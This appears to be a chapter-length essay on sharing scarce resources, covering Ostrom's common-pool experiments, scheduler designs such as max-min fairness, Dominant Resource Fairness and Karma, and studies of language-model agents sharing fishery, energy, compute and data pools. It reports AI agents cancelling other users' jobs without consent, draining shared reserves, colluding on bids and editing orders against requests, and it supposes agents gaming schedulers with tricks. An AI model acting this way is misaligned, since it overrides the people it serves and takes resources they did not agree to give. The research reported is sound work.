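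8. **Nested levels.** Small groups govern themselves within larger ones. Computing often works this way already, with a user's quota inside a team's budget and the team's budget inside a provider's limits. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives the example of algorithmic trading, where a firm's own risk controls operate under an exchange's automatic halts and a regulator's rules.

Reid and colleagues also recommend automatic cut-offs that slow or stop all agents when total use passes a threshold, and they want the threshold kept secret so that agents can't exploit it. Keeping it secret may conflict with the third principle, because users can hardly help revise a limit they don't know.

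### Talk, fines and votes in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested talk and fines separately and together. Eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. The group's gain over the safe option is proportional to X(72 − X), where X is its total investment in the pool, so the gain is greatest at 36 tokens. If seven people put in a total of 56 tokens, the eighth person's gain from putting in *x* is proportional to *x*(16 − *x*), which is greatest at 8. If all eight people put in 8, the total is 64 and the group earns only 39 per cent of the greatest possible gain.

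In some versions, each participant could pay a fee after each round to fine another, whose investments everyone could see under a number instead of a name. The experimenters subtracted both fees and fines from earnings. Ostrom's later survey gives the results for groups with 25 tokens per person:

| | Gain, per cent of the maximum | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 21 | 21 |
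| Fines only | 37 | 9 |
| One discussion | 55 | 55 |
| Discussion before every round | 73 | 73 |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85 | 67 |
| Discussion, with fines the group had voted for | 93 | 90 |

Fines without discussion left people worse off than no fines, because participants used them too much, sometimes against people they suspected of having fined them. Discussion helped even though nothing enforced the promises. When people could talk before every round, they broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent in groups that had voted for fines. The groups that voted for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, since the last row covers only groups that adopted them.

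Discussion did more than spread information. In a related experiment, the researcher told participants which joint strategy would earn the group the most, but this changed their behaviour for only one round. Apparently people also needed to hear one another agree to the strategy, or to be able to complain when someone broke the agreement.

In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 84 people played a public goods game for thirty rounds in groups of twelve. Before each round, each player chose to join a community with sanctions or one without. In both, each member had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In the community with sanctions, members then received 20 more tokens and could spend one to give another member one token or to take three away.

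Most people avoided the sanctioning community at first. By the final rounds, about 93 per cent had joined it, and contributions there averaged 18.3 tokens over the experiment. Punishing someone in the last round costs a token and brings the punisher no money, so self-interest alone would not sustain the system. It worked because enough people were willing to punish at their own expense. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. The result held in five, and in the other two the effect was weaker but in the same direction.

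Willingness to punish can also do harm. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, found that people in many societies often punished generous contributors in public goods experiments.

Language models differ in how often they choose a community with sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model choose between communities with and without sanctions over fifteen rounds. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B chose the sanctioning community almost every time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. Copies of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, chose it 28 per cent of the time and contributed an average of 5.4. The prompts stated no goal, so part of this difference may come from what each model took the goal to be.

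People in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished at all. The models' method destroyed fewer tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. But rewards leave a free-rider with everything it gained. The most cooperative groups contained almost no free-riders to deter, so their success is weak evidence that the sanctions worked.

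In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the chance to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered language-model agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents also barely punished more after being punished themselves. A shared deployment that relied on its agents to discipline one another might therefore lose resources to punishment without gaining cooperation.

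### Penalties that grow

Harré analyzes graduated sanctions in a Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to the cluster's, where a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Each defection carries a penalty of λ*k*, where *k* is the number of times the player has already defected and λ sets the severity. Once λ*k* is above 1, cooperating is the dominant strategy.

With λ = 0.5, the sequence is:

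| Earlier defections | Penalty | Net gain from defecting again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The first offence carries no penalty, so a player is not punished for an honest mistake or a single false alarm. In this example, though, a player that plans ahead can still gain by defecting early. It is penalised only when it defects again, so it can take the two profitable defections, keep the 1.5 it has gained, and cooperate from then on. The payoffs therefore don't support Harré's expectation that such players will avoid even the early defections because these raise later penalties. A planner might save the two defections for the nights when grabbing gains the most. If the count of offences also fell over time, which Harré suggests as a way to forgive old ones, the planner could grab again whenever the count had fallen far enough.

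Graduated sanctions also depend heavily on detection. If the log records only one grab in ten, the expected penalty per grab is 0.05*k*, where *k* is the number of recorded grabs. That number must pass 20 before the expected penalty exceeds the gain from grabbing, which takes about two hundred grabs.

### A pool that regrows

Overuse has so far caused harm on the same night, but with a fishery or a battery that recharges, the harm comes later. The stock users leave determines how much they will have next time.

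In a simple example, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. If five fishers take 10 tons each, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so they can repeat this every month. A fisher who expects the others to take only 10 tons each could instead take the remaining 60 and end the fishery. Taking 10 tons every month is worth 10/(1 − δ), where δ is now the value of a ton caught next month relative to a ton caught this month. This is at least as good as taking 60 tons once if 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 60, or δ ≥ 5/6.

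With N fishers sharing the same 50 tons a month, the threshold is

δ ≥ N/(N + 1).

A sole owner preserves the lake if δ is at least one half, but sixty-four fishers need a δ of about 0.985. Below one half, even a sole owner does best by emptying the lake, so depletion involves no dilemma. Between one half and the fishers' threshold, the group would gain by preserving the lake, but each fisher would gain by emptying it. Above the threshold, restraint is an equilibrium, and fishers who empty the lake have made a collective mistake. Each may still have acted rationally, because a fisher who expects the others to take everything this month can save nothing by holding back.

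Many models use a smoother regrowth rule, called logistic growth. A stock S with capacity K grows in each period by

*r*S(1 − S/K),

where *r* is the growth rate. Regrowth is zero when the pool is empty or full and greatest when it is half full, at *r*K/4. With K = 60 and *r* = 0.611, the pool regains 9.17 units a round at a stock of 30. If users draw 11 units a round from that point, the first round costs them less than 2 units of stock. But a smaller stock also regrows more slowly, and the pool is empty in the tenth round.

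### Language models with a renewable pool

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built the lake into a simulation called GovSim, along with a pasture and a polluted river. Five copies of a model chose their catches privately, then saw what each had taken and talked. A run succeeded if the resource survived for twelve months. GPT-4o succeeded most often, in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo with 40. Most of the smaller models emptied the pool in the first month, so each agent got 20 units on average instead of the 120 it would have got over the year with restraint.

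Letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse of the pool by 21 per cent. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. The others could not fine the newcomer, but in some runs they persuaded it to take less.

These models are now old, but a recent experiment found overuse in newer ones and identified the point where it begins. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a model in charge of four households that shared an energy reserve. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25, so together they were 11 short each night. An agent could store its surplus, give some to the reserve, switch off some demand or draw on the reserve. The public grid covered any remaining shortfall.

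Each agent had instructions to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had drawn. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know this.

The reserve followed the logistic rule, with a capacity of 60 and an opening stock of 30. The researchers changed only its growth rate, so that its greatest regrowth was above, equal to or below the 11 kilowatt-hours of demand. They then measured how far the stock fell short, on average, of the level at which regrowth is greatest. The last two rows show computed results for self-interested households with different discount factors (all figures are shortfalls in per cent):

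| Greatest regrowth per round | 13.75 | 11 | 10 | 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 0 | 13.2 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.5 | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 35.5 | 57.6 |
| Self-interested households, δ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 35.6 | 58.2 |
| Self-interested households, δ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents preserved the reserve when it could meet their demand and overused it otherwise. At the lowest growth rate, 29 of 30 groups nearly emptied it, and more than 93 per cent of the energy they had to take from the grid was taken in the second half of the run, so the shortage fell on the same agents that had drained the reserve.

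They could have avoided this if each household had saved about half a kilowatt-hour a night, a twentieth of its demand, because demand exceeded regrowth by less than 2 kilowatt-hours. In the computed benchmark, households with a discount factor of 0.95 preserve the reserve without any fines, promises or concern for one another, but at 0.90 they drain it almost exactly as Grok did.

With more reasoning, Gemini's shortfall at the lowest growth rate fell from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent, while the other two models' shortfalls did not change significantly.

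### Hundreds of agents

Willis and colleagues studied a common pool shared by groups of 4 to 256 agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies under instructions that favoured either the group or the agent itself, and then turn these into programs. In each of twenty rounds, a program could take a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. The pool recovered fully if every program took the restrained share, but if all took double from a full pool, they emptied it permanently in one round.

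An agent is less affected by its own overuse in a larger group. One agent that takes double from a full pool lowers the next round's stock by 16 per cent in a group of four, but by only 0.8 per cent in a group of sixty-four. The programs saw how many players had shown restraint in the last round but not which ones, so they could not punish a particular offender.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. In groups of four, 56 per cent of users ended up with group-minded instructions, and the population achieved 91 per cent of the possible gains. In groups of sixty-four, the figures were 19 and 15 per cent. Even when all sixty-four programs in a group were Gemini programs with group-minded instructions, the group achieved only about half the possible gains.

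Large groups of people can avoid this failure. Ostrom cites the Nepalese irrigation systems, which had up to 475 users and whose performance was not significantly related to the number of users. Those farmers had rules and could identify who broke them. The contrast suggests that group size does the most harm when nobody can trace overuse to a particular user, though farmers and short programs differ in many other ways.

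### Missing rules and short-sighted agents

The human experiments are the best evidence that rules matter, because Ostrom and colleagues changed the rules while keeping the pool the same. The simulation of 512 users also shows that, without rules, competition can remove the restraint some agents start with. The energy experiment did not test fines, so it cannot show whether they would have saved the reserve.

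The benchmark households had no rules and still preserved the reserve when they gave the future enough weight, so a common pool can survive without them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the models behaved like impatient users, but allow that poor planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behavior. The benchmark considers only simple fixed policies and finds one approximate equilibrium, so patient but distrustful agents might reach another in which they drain the pool.

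The agents may have expected a short run rather than been impatient. A discount factor of 0.90 corresponds to an expected ten rounds and one of 0.95 to twenty. Nobody told the agents how long the run would last, so one that expected about ten rounds could have drained the reserve without making a mistake. Telling the agents the expected length would test this. Giving one agent the whole reserve would separate the other explanations, because distrust couldn't explain why an agent drained a pool that only it used.

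GovSim offers some evidence that older models failed to work out the consequences of their actions. Piatti and colleagues found that the resource lasted significantly longer when they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The prompt, reproduced in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), includes the amount each agent can take before the stock begins to shrink. In the laboratory, people who learned the best joint strategy soon went back to overusing the pool, so ignorance seems to have been a larger part of the problem for the models than for people.

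An immediate fine can deter impatient users as well as patient ones, because the condition *q*F > *g* does not include the discount factor δ. But a fine only works on agents that respond to incentives, and most models in the collective-risk experiment did not. With agents like these, an operator would do better to enforce the limit directly than to fine them for exceeding it.

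## Sharing compute

Compute can be scarce in at least three ways. A fixed budget, such as the overnight cluster's, shrinks with every job, so whatever one agent leaves unused is available to the others later. A capacity that refills, such as the same cluster's cap on tokens per minute, resets every minute. Unused capacity is lost, so an agent that holds back helps the others only if they are short at the time. In a queue, an agent that gives up its place helps only those behind it.

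Whether agents can sustain restraint among themselves depends on who sees overuse, who can stop it and whether the same agents meet again. The simulations of Paliskara and colleagues include all three cases, the queue being one for merging software changes before a release:

| | Who sees use | Who can block it | Do the same agents meet again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget | Every agent, on a dashboard showing each job's owner and spending | Any agent can cancel any job, and a log names the one that did | Probably the next night |
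| Tokens per minute | Every agent, on the same dashboard | The scheduler, which cuts jobs back when demand exceeds the cap | Every minute of the same night |
| Merge queue | Every agent can list the waiting runs | Any agent can cancel any run, under its own name | Probably at the next release |

A team that shares a cluster is therefore well placed to reciprocate, at least outside the experiment, where each night was independent of the others. Customers of a commercial service usually are not, because a customer's agent can see that its requests were refused but not who caused the refusals, and only the provider can block anyone.

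### How a scheduler changes the game

In Nadia's and Omar's table, an agent gains by grabbing because the cluster lets it use the other's half of the budget. Suppose the scheduler instead gives each agent its own budget for twenty jobs and deducts any rework an agent causes from that agent's budget. Whatever the other does, an agent that grabs then loses half its budget and finishes ten jobs, while one that holds back still finishes twenty. Holding back is therefore dominant, as it was under the contract, but no agent has to sign anything.

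Fixed shares waste compute, however, when an agent needs less than its share. Many schedulers avoid this by using max-min fairness. They divide the resource equally, give any agent that needs less only that amount, and divide the remainder equally among the rest. If three agents share a processor and one needs only 20 per cent of it, the other two get 40 per cent each.

Under this rule an agent gains nothing by overstating its needs. If the scheduler already meets the agent's true demand, extra compute is useless to the agent. If not, the agent already has as large a share as any other agent, and a bigger request does not raise that share.

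The simulated cluster follows a different rule. When demand exceeds the cap, its scheduler splits capacity in proportion to each job's request. The cap is enough for 200 workers. If Nadia's and Omar's agents each run 200, each gets half the capacity, but if Nadia's alone raises its number to 600, it gets three quarters. If both do so, each gets half again, with more rework. The scheduler's rule creates this dilemma, and a different rule would remove it.

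### Several resources at once

Jobs usually need processors and memory in different proportions, so "an equal share" has no obvious meaning. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes comparing agents by their shares of their dominant resources. An agent's dominant resource is the one for which it needs the largest fraction of the total supply. The scheduler equalises these shares and makes them as large as it can.

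In their example, a system has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors, at 1/3 per task. If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*, their dominant shares are equal when 2*x*/9 = *y*/3, or *y* = 2*x*/3. The tasks then use *x* + 3*y* = 3*x* processors, and all nine are busy when *x* is 3 and *y* is 2:

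| | Processors | Memory | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, three tasks | 3 | 12 GB | 2/3 of the memory |
| B, two tasks | 6 | 2 GB | 2/3 of the processors |

Four gigabytes are left over, but no task can run without a processor. Both agents gain by sharing, because with half the system each (4.5 processors and 9 GB), A could run only 2.25 tasks and B 1.5, if tasks can be divided.

Lying does not help here either. If A claims to need 6 GB per task, its dominant share rises faster with each task. The scheduler gives A 13.5 GB but only 2.25 processors, so it runs 2.25 tasks instead of 3. In a talk on the paper, Ghodsi and colleagues compared this with a market in which every agent starts with an equal share of each resource and trades. The market uses more of the system, but an agent can gain by lying. B gets enough for about 1.64 tasks if it is honest and 1.8 if it claims to need 2 GB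 per task.

The talk also gives cases of people cheating real schedulers. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, and some users ran pointless loops to qualify. An AI agent told to get its user's jobs done might well find similar tricks.

The rule also treats the whole system as one large machine. *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers* (Wang, Li and Liang, 2014) splits the same 9 processors and 18 GB between two servers, one with 1 processor and 14 GB and the other with 8 processors and 4 GB. Each server can hold only one of A's tasks, so A cannot run the three tasks the rule allots it.

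### Demand that varies

The argument for honesty covers only a single allocation. When demand changes, a request made now can affect what an agent gets later, so an agent may gain by overstating its need. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three users, six units of a resource and five periods. User C needs only one unit at first. If the scheduler fixes the shares at the start, C gets 3 useful units over the five periods by being honest and 5 by claiming to need two.

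When max-min fairness is applied separately in each period, users again do best by reporting their demand truthfully, but their total allocations can be unequal. User A gets 10 units in total and C only 5, although their average demand is the same. C needs little early on, so A uses what C leaves, and the scheduler doesn't take this into account when C later needs more than its share.

Karma uses credits to record what users lend and borrow. It guarantees each user part of an equal share (half, in the example). A user earns a credit for each guaranteed unit it doesn't need that someone else borrows, and spends a credit for each unit it takes above its guarantee. When units are scarce, the users with the most credits get them first. By the fourth period C has 11 credits, compared with 6 for A and 7 for B, and receives four of the six units. All three users end with 8. The credits work like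 a reputation that the scheduler acts on automatically, so no agent has to punish another.

A user that overstates its demand gets units it can't use and loses priority later. Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that overstating never increases a user's total useful allocation, though only for the version of Karma with no guaranteed share. Understating can help, because it gives the user a stronger claim later. The gain is at most 50 per cent and requires knowing everyone's future demand. With four users, a wrong forecast can cut the user's total useful allocation to a third. A group that colludes can at most double its allocation by understating, a limit that may matter if many users' agents run on the same model.

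Credits do not guarantee that everyone gains by sharing. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) simulated fifty agents using demand data from a Google cluster. Under Karma, about 36 per cent of the agents got less than they would have from keeping their own fixed share, although the worst-off lost only about 4 per cent. An agent has a reason to leave the pool if its principal notices such a loss.

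Their alternative, LendRecoup, gives lenders first claim on what they have lent. Suppose three agents each contribute one unit a round. Two of them want two units in every round, while the third wants none for two rounds and then six. Max-min fairness gives them 4, 4 and 1 units in total. Under LendRecoup, the third agent gets all three units in the last round, and each agent ends with 3.

Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that ignores agents' identities can repay lenders in this way, leave no useful unit idle and also make honesty the best policy over many rounds. In their proof, an agent that needs one unit in the first round pretends to need none, builds up credit and ends five rounds with 4.5 useful units instead of 4. LendRecoup guarantees only that a lie brings no gain in the same round, so an agent that can foresee a shortage may still gain by pretending to be idle.

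### Bidding for capacity

None of these rules accounts for how much a job matters. Nadia's jobs provide evidence for a launch review and Omar's refresh a dashboard, but a max-min scheduler gives their tokens equal weight. Agents can express the difference through bids. In the Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed for communication networks in 1997, each agent bids a payment and receives capacity in proportion to it. An agent that bids *x* when all the bids add up to X pays *x* and gets a fraction *x*/X of the capacity.

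Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents. An agent that bids *x* against a bid of *y* then earns 2*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. Both bidding 0.5 is the Nash equilibrium, and each then pays 0.5 for half the capacity, which is worth 1. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but pay much less:

| | Other agent bids 0.1 | Other agent bids 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bids 0.1 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.23, 1.17 |
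| Agent bids 0.5 | 1.17, 0.23 | 0.50, 0.50 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation only moves money from whoever collects the bids to the agents, without improving the use of the cluster.

When agents value capacity differently, the equilibrium also loses some of the possible value. If the capacity is worth 2 to one agent and 1 to the other, the first gets two thirds, for a total value of 1.67 out of a possible 2. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that the equilibrium always preserves at least three quarters of the possible value. If the two agents matched each other's bids instead, they would split the capacity equally and produce only 1.5, because their bids would no longer show who values it more.

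Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro play this game. Agents told to maximise only their current-round payoff settled at the Nash equilibrium. When the goal was to maximise total payoff over ten rounds, two agents learned to keep their bids low. In one run, an agent bid 0.1 while its partner bid 0.2. The lower bidder calculated that it was earning 0.57, up from 0.50 at the start, and kept its bid at 0.1 to invite its partner to match it.

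The prompt for that version, however, explained that lower bids would save everyone money, and recommended bidding low, matching low bids and punishing high ones. The result therefore shows that the model can follow a plan for collusion, but not that it would come up with one itself. With more than two agents, cooperation failed when they saw only the total of the bids. The total would be enough for grim trigger if the agents knew what it would be when everyone cooperated. But they did not know how many others were bidding, so a high total did not necessarily mean that anyone had defected.

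### One coordinator or an agent for each user

An agent that receives input from every user can more easily decide whose jobs matter most. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent serving every user (a coordinator) with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four environments, usually running each combination twenty times. They kept every request simple enough for a current model so that the comparison would measure coordination more than skill.

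The table gives results for coordinators and for teams whose agents could exchange messages. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a percentage of the best possible, and the others show success rates:

| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
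| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Group orders | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

The gaps alone do not show that the agents were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a coordinator has no rivals but also has all the information and can carry out a whole plan by itself. If the dilemma were the cause, we would expect each agent to act quickly for its own user, take more than the group could sustain, and keep doing so after a friendly conversation, but most of the failures look different.

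### Agents that do nothing

In the token-budget environment, between four and sixteen researchers shared one night's budget. The agents had to infer how much each job mattered from the researchers' messages, which described deadlines and consequences. Teams of agents that could not communicate reached only 7 per cent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. Communication between agents therefore helped a good deal, although nothing bound them to what they said.

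The main problem was a lack of initiative. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action affecting the jobs, but in teams of sixteen only 10 per cent did. For GPT-5.6-sol the share fell from 82 to 25 per cent. In 96 per cent of the runs with sixteen GPT-5.6-terra agents, no agent tried to do anything in the last third of the night. Larger teams also started later and used more tokens on jobs that never finished, and both were associated with lower scores.

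Doing nothing does not serve an agent's own user, although it may look like free-riding because the agent's jobs keep using the shared budget. On the four-researcher cluster, jobs start automatically, and if no agent intervenes, the budget runs out before any of them finish. If the other three agents did nothing, Nadia's could pause thirty of its forty jobs, run the other ten with eight workers each, and then do the same with ten more. Under the cluster's rules, it would finish twenty jobs in under four hours, just before the budget ran out. A selfish agent that understood the rules would have acted, so a Prisoner's Dilemma does not predict this failure.

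Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version raised the team's score at every team size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources used, teams with a lead beat the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen.

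Leads with no power to enforce anything still succeeded, which suggests that teams mostly lacked someone to make decisions. However, the researchers also told the users' agents to follow the lead's decisions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of having a decision-maker. The comparison with the coordinator is also uneven, because every lead was told to put the budget where it would do most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

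### Agents that do things in the wrong order

In the merge queue, four users each wanted a software change repaired, tested and merged before a release deadline. In one scenario the changes needed 130 minutes on the only test machine, but the deadline was 105 minutes away, so the best plan was to merge three and drop the fourth.

These teams did act, but they didn't merge changes in order of importance. Coordinators merged the more valuable of two changes first in at least 97 per cent of pairs, while teams did so in only 19 to 49 per cent, which is no better than a random order. The queue was first come, first served, so an agent with a minor change had a selfish reason to hurry, and that part of the setup does fit a dilemma.

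Changing the agents' instructions helps to separate the two explanations. The averages over three scenarios, as percentages of the best plan's value, were:

| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 81 | 78 |
| Told to treat the four changes as one release | 84 | 80 |
| Told the release manager's order of priority | 96 | 83 |
| Told the order and that the last change is out | 81 | 98 |
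| Also given a lead who announces the cut | 97 | 97 |

Giving the agents a common goal barely helped, even though they were also instructed to agree on an order early and rank the changes by value. This suggests that conflicting goals were not the main problem. Telling them the order helped Opus 5 more than Sonnet 5, which also needed to be told that the last change was out. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead with no guidance cut the score from 65 to 38 per cent for Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 per cent for Sonnet 5. The versions that specified an order were run only about five times per scenario, so small differences between them mean little.

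### Facts and messages that arrive too late

In the clinic, between 17 and 52 agents each handled one caller to a fully booked practice. To get an urgent patient seen the same day, an agent had to free a routine patient's appointment and find that patient another one. A run counted as a success for a patient only if both happened.

Sometimes no single call revealed the urgency. In one scenario, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, rings to postpone next week's blood test. Later his daughter rings about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has given him an antibiotic. Together, the two drugs mean he needs the test today, but each agent knows about only one of them. Splitting the facts this way cut the success rate of GPT-5.6-sol teams from 93 to 57 per cent, while the GPT-5.6-sol coordinator's rate fell only from 97 to 93 per cent.

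Opus 5 teams had a different problem. In 80 per cent of the cases in which they missed a patient whose facts were spread out, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run. These teams often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a waiting-list place, self-care advice or the emergency department. These agents were too reluctant to take appointments for their own patients, the opposite of what one would expect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

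The agents could already read shared notes and a shared calendar, and Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without direct messages (81 per cent) than with them (70 per cent). When the researchers told agents not to fob off urgent patients, to act on what other callers said and to book before ending the call, success rose from 70 to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 per cent for Sonnet 5. Teams of both models then did better than their coordinators, which did not receive the same instructions.

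Group orders failed partly because messages arrived too late. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one person in each group made a particular request. In one scenario Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks the group not to spend its budget on special gluten-free dishes because two ordinary side dishes will be enough for him. Across the four models tested, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request at least 94 per cent of the time, but had received it before ordering only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. The system delivered messages between turns, so an agent could finish the order while a message was still waiting.

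Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with different remedies. When agents simply tried again, they honoured the request in 45.5 per cent of cases with Opus 5 and 30.3 per cent with Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rates to 73.1 and 62.3 per cent, without requiring any agent to become more cooperative.

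Agents that read the request did not always follow it. Depending on the model, agents made at least one edit that went against the request in roughly two thirds to three quarters of runs. Some removed an item the person had asked for, and others added one the person had declined. Adding a declined item, such as an expensive dish that Darius did not want, is a failure but hardly a selfish one.

### Where incentives remain a problem

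The clearest sign of conflict came from the token budget. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a night on average, Sonnet 5 about 0.6 times, and Opus 5 never. Nights with such interference usually had higher total scores than nights without it in the same scenario, whereas defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma lowers the total. A user whose jobs disappeared overnight would probably still call it defection. Some of these agents may have been setting priorities that nobody else would set, at the expense of users who had not agreed.

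The agents still had an incentive to grab compute, though their passivity may have hidden it. An agent that could work out the plan for finishing twenty of Nadia's jobs would gain from it as long as the others stayed idle. If all four agents ran eighty workers each, they would need capacity for 320 on a cluster with room for 200, and rework would use up part of the budget. Where these agents failed to act, better ones could therefore race for compute, as the Prisoner's Dilemma predicts, unless the scheduler limits how much each can take.

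## Sharing data

One agent can use a dataset without leaving less for the others, which is not true of compute. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, point out that, privacy aside, free access to existing data does the most good. But somebody has to pay to collect the data and run the servers that deliver them, and false or careless contributions can spoil a dataset for everyone.

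### Why agents collect too little

Suppose that N agents train on one joint dataset. When it holds *n* samples, each agent suffers an error cost of *k*/*n*, and each sample costs *c* to collect. An agent that collects *m* of the samples therefore bears

*k*/*n* + *cm*.

Collecting one more sample lowers the agent's own loss from error by about *k*/*n*² and costs the agent *c*. Self-interested agents stop collecting when these amounts are equal, at *n* = √(*k*/*c*). But each sample lowers the error of all N agents, so the group's combined error loss and collection cost is N*k*/*n* + *cn*, which is lowest at *n* = √(N*k*/*c*).

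With *k* = 10,000, *c* = 1 and four agents, self-interested agents stop at 100 samples, but the group does best with 200. If the agents split the collecting equally, their costs are:

| | Size of dataset | Error cost per agent | Collection cost per agent | Total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 100 each | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Free sharing | 100 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Group's best | 200 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

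Free sharing saves each of the four agents from collecting the full amount separately, but it gives them no more data than one agent would have collected alone. Larger groups fall further short of the amount that would be best for them. A hundred self-interested agents would still stop at 100 samples in total, although the best amount would be 1,000.

If each agent could collect only 25 or 50 samples, this would be a Prisoner's Dilemma like the public goods game, because collecting 25 would give an agent a lower cost whatever the others chose. If agents can choose any amount, the game is closer to chicken, because an agent whose partners collect nothing does best to collect all 100 samples itself. Its cost is then 200, and the other three agents each have a cost of 100.

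When agents share data and some can collect it more cheaply than others, the agent with the lowest costs collects all of it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for a broad class of learning problems. They give the example of a law that makes developers of self-driving cars pool their data. Each company would collect less because it could use the others' data, and all would end up training on about as much data as before the law. If the data were too expensive for any single company to collect, none would collect any, even if the companies could easily afford it together.

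### A model that depends on the contribution

The proposed remedy uses a central server that trains the models and can deliberately give agents less accurate ones. An agent that contributes no more data than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. For each additional sample the agent contributes, the server improves its model by an amount worth slightly more than the cost of collecting that sample, until the agent has the model trained on everyone's data.

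With the numbers above, each agent collects its first 100 samples for its own benefit. Each further sample lowers its error cost by slightly more than 1, so it keeps collecting until it has earned the full model, at about 187 samples. The pool grows to about 746 samples, and no agent receives a degraded model.

The agents gain nothing from this. Each has an error cost of about 13 and a collection cost of about 187, for a total of 200, the same as it would bear alone. Under free sharing, the total would be only 125. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that their rule always leaves contributors exactly as well off as if they had worked alone, because it uses the whole gain from cooperation to get more data. The benefit goes to the people who use the models, so a regulator that wants safer cars might like the rule, but agents that write their own rules would not.

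Such agents could use a simpler rule in this example. The server gives the full model to any agent that contributes at least 50 samples, and an agent that contributes less gets a model trained only on its own data. Contributing less than 50 would leave an agent with a cost of more than 250, so all four contribute 50 and bear a cost of 100 each, which is the best outcome for the group.

Both rules require a server that keeps its commitments and can tell what each agent has contributed. To set the right rewards, the server in the original scheme must also know what a sample costs each agent. Karimireddy and colleagues extend the scheme to unknown costs, but the server must then give up something to get honest reports. They assume that all samples are equally valuable and do not address fake data.

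Fake data could undo either rule. Suppose one agent submits 50 invented samples that cost it nothing and neither help nor harm the model. Its cost is then about 67 instead of 100, and each honest agent's cost rises to about 117. Invented samples that mislead the model would do more damage. A contributor could also pass its model on to an agent that contributed nothing.

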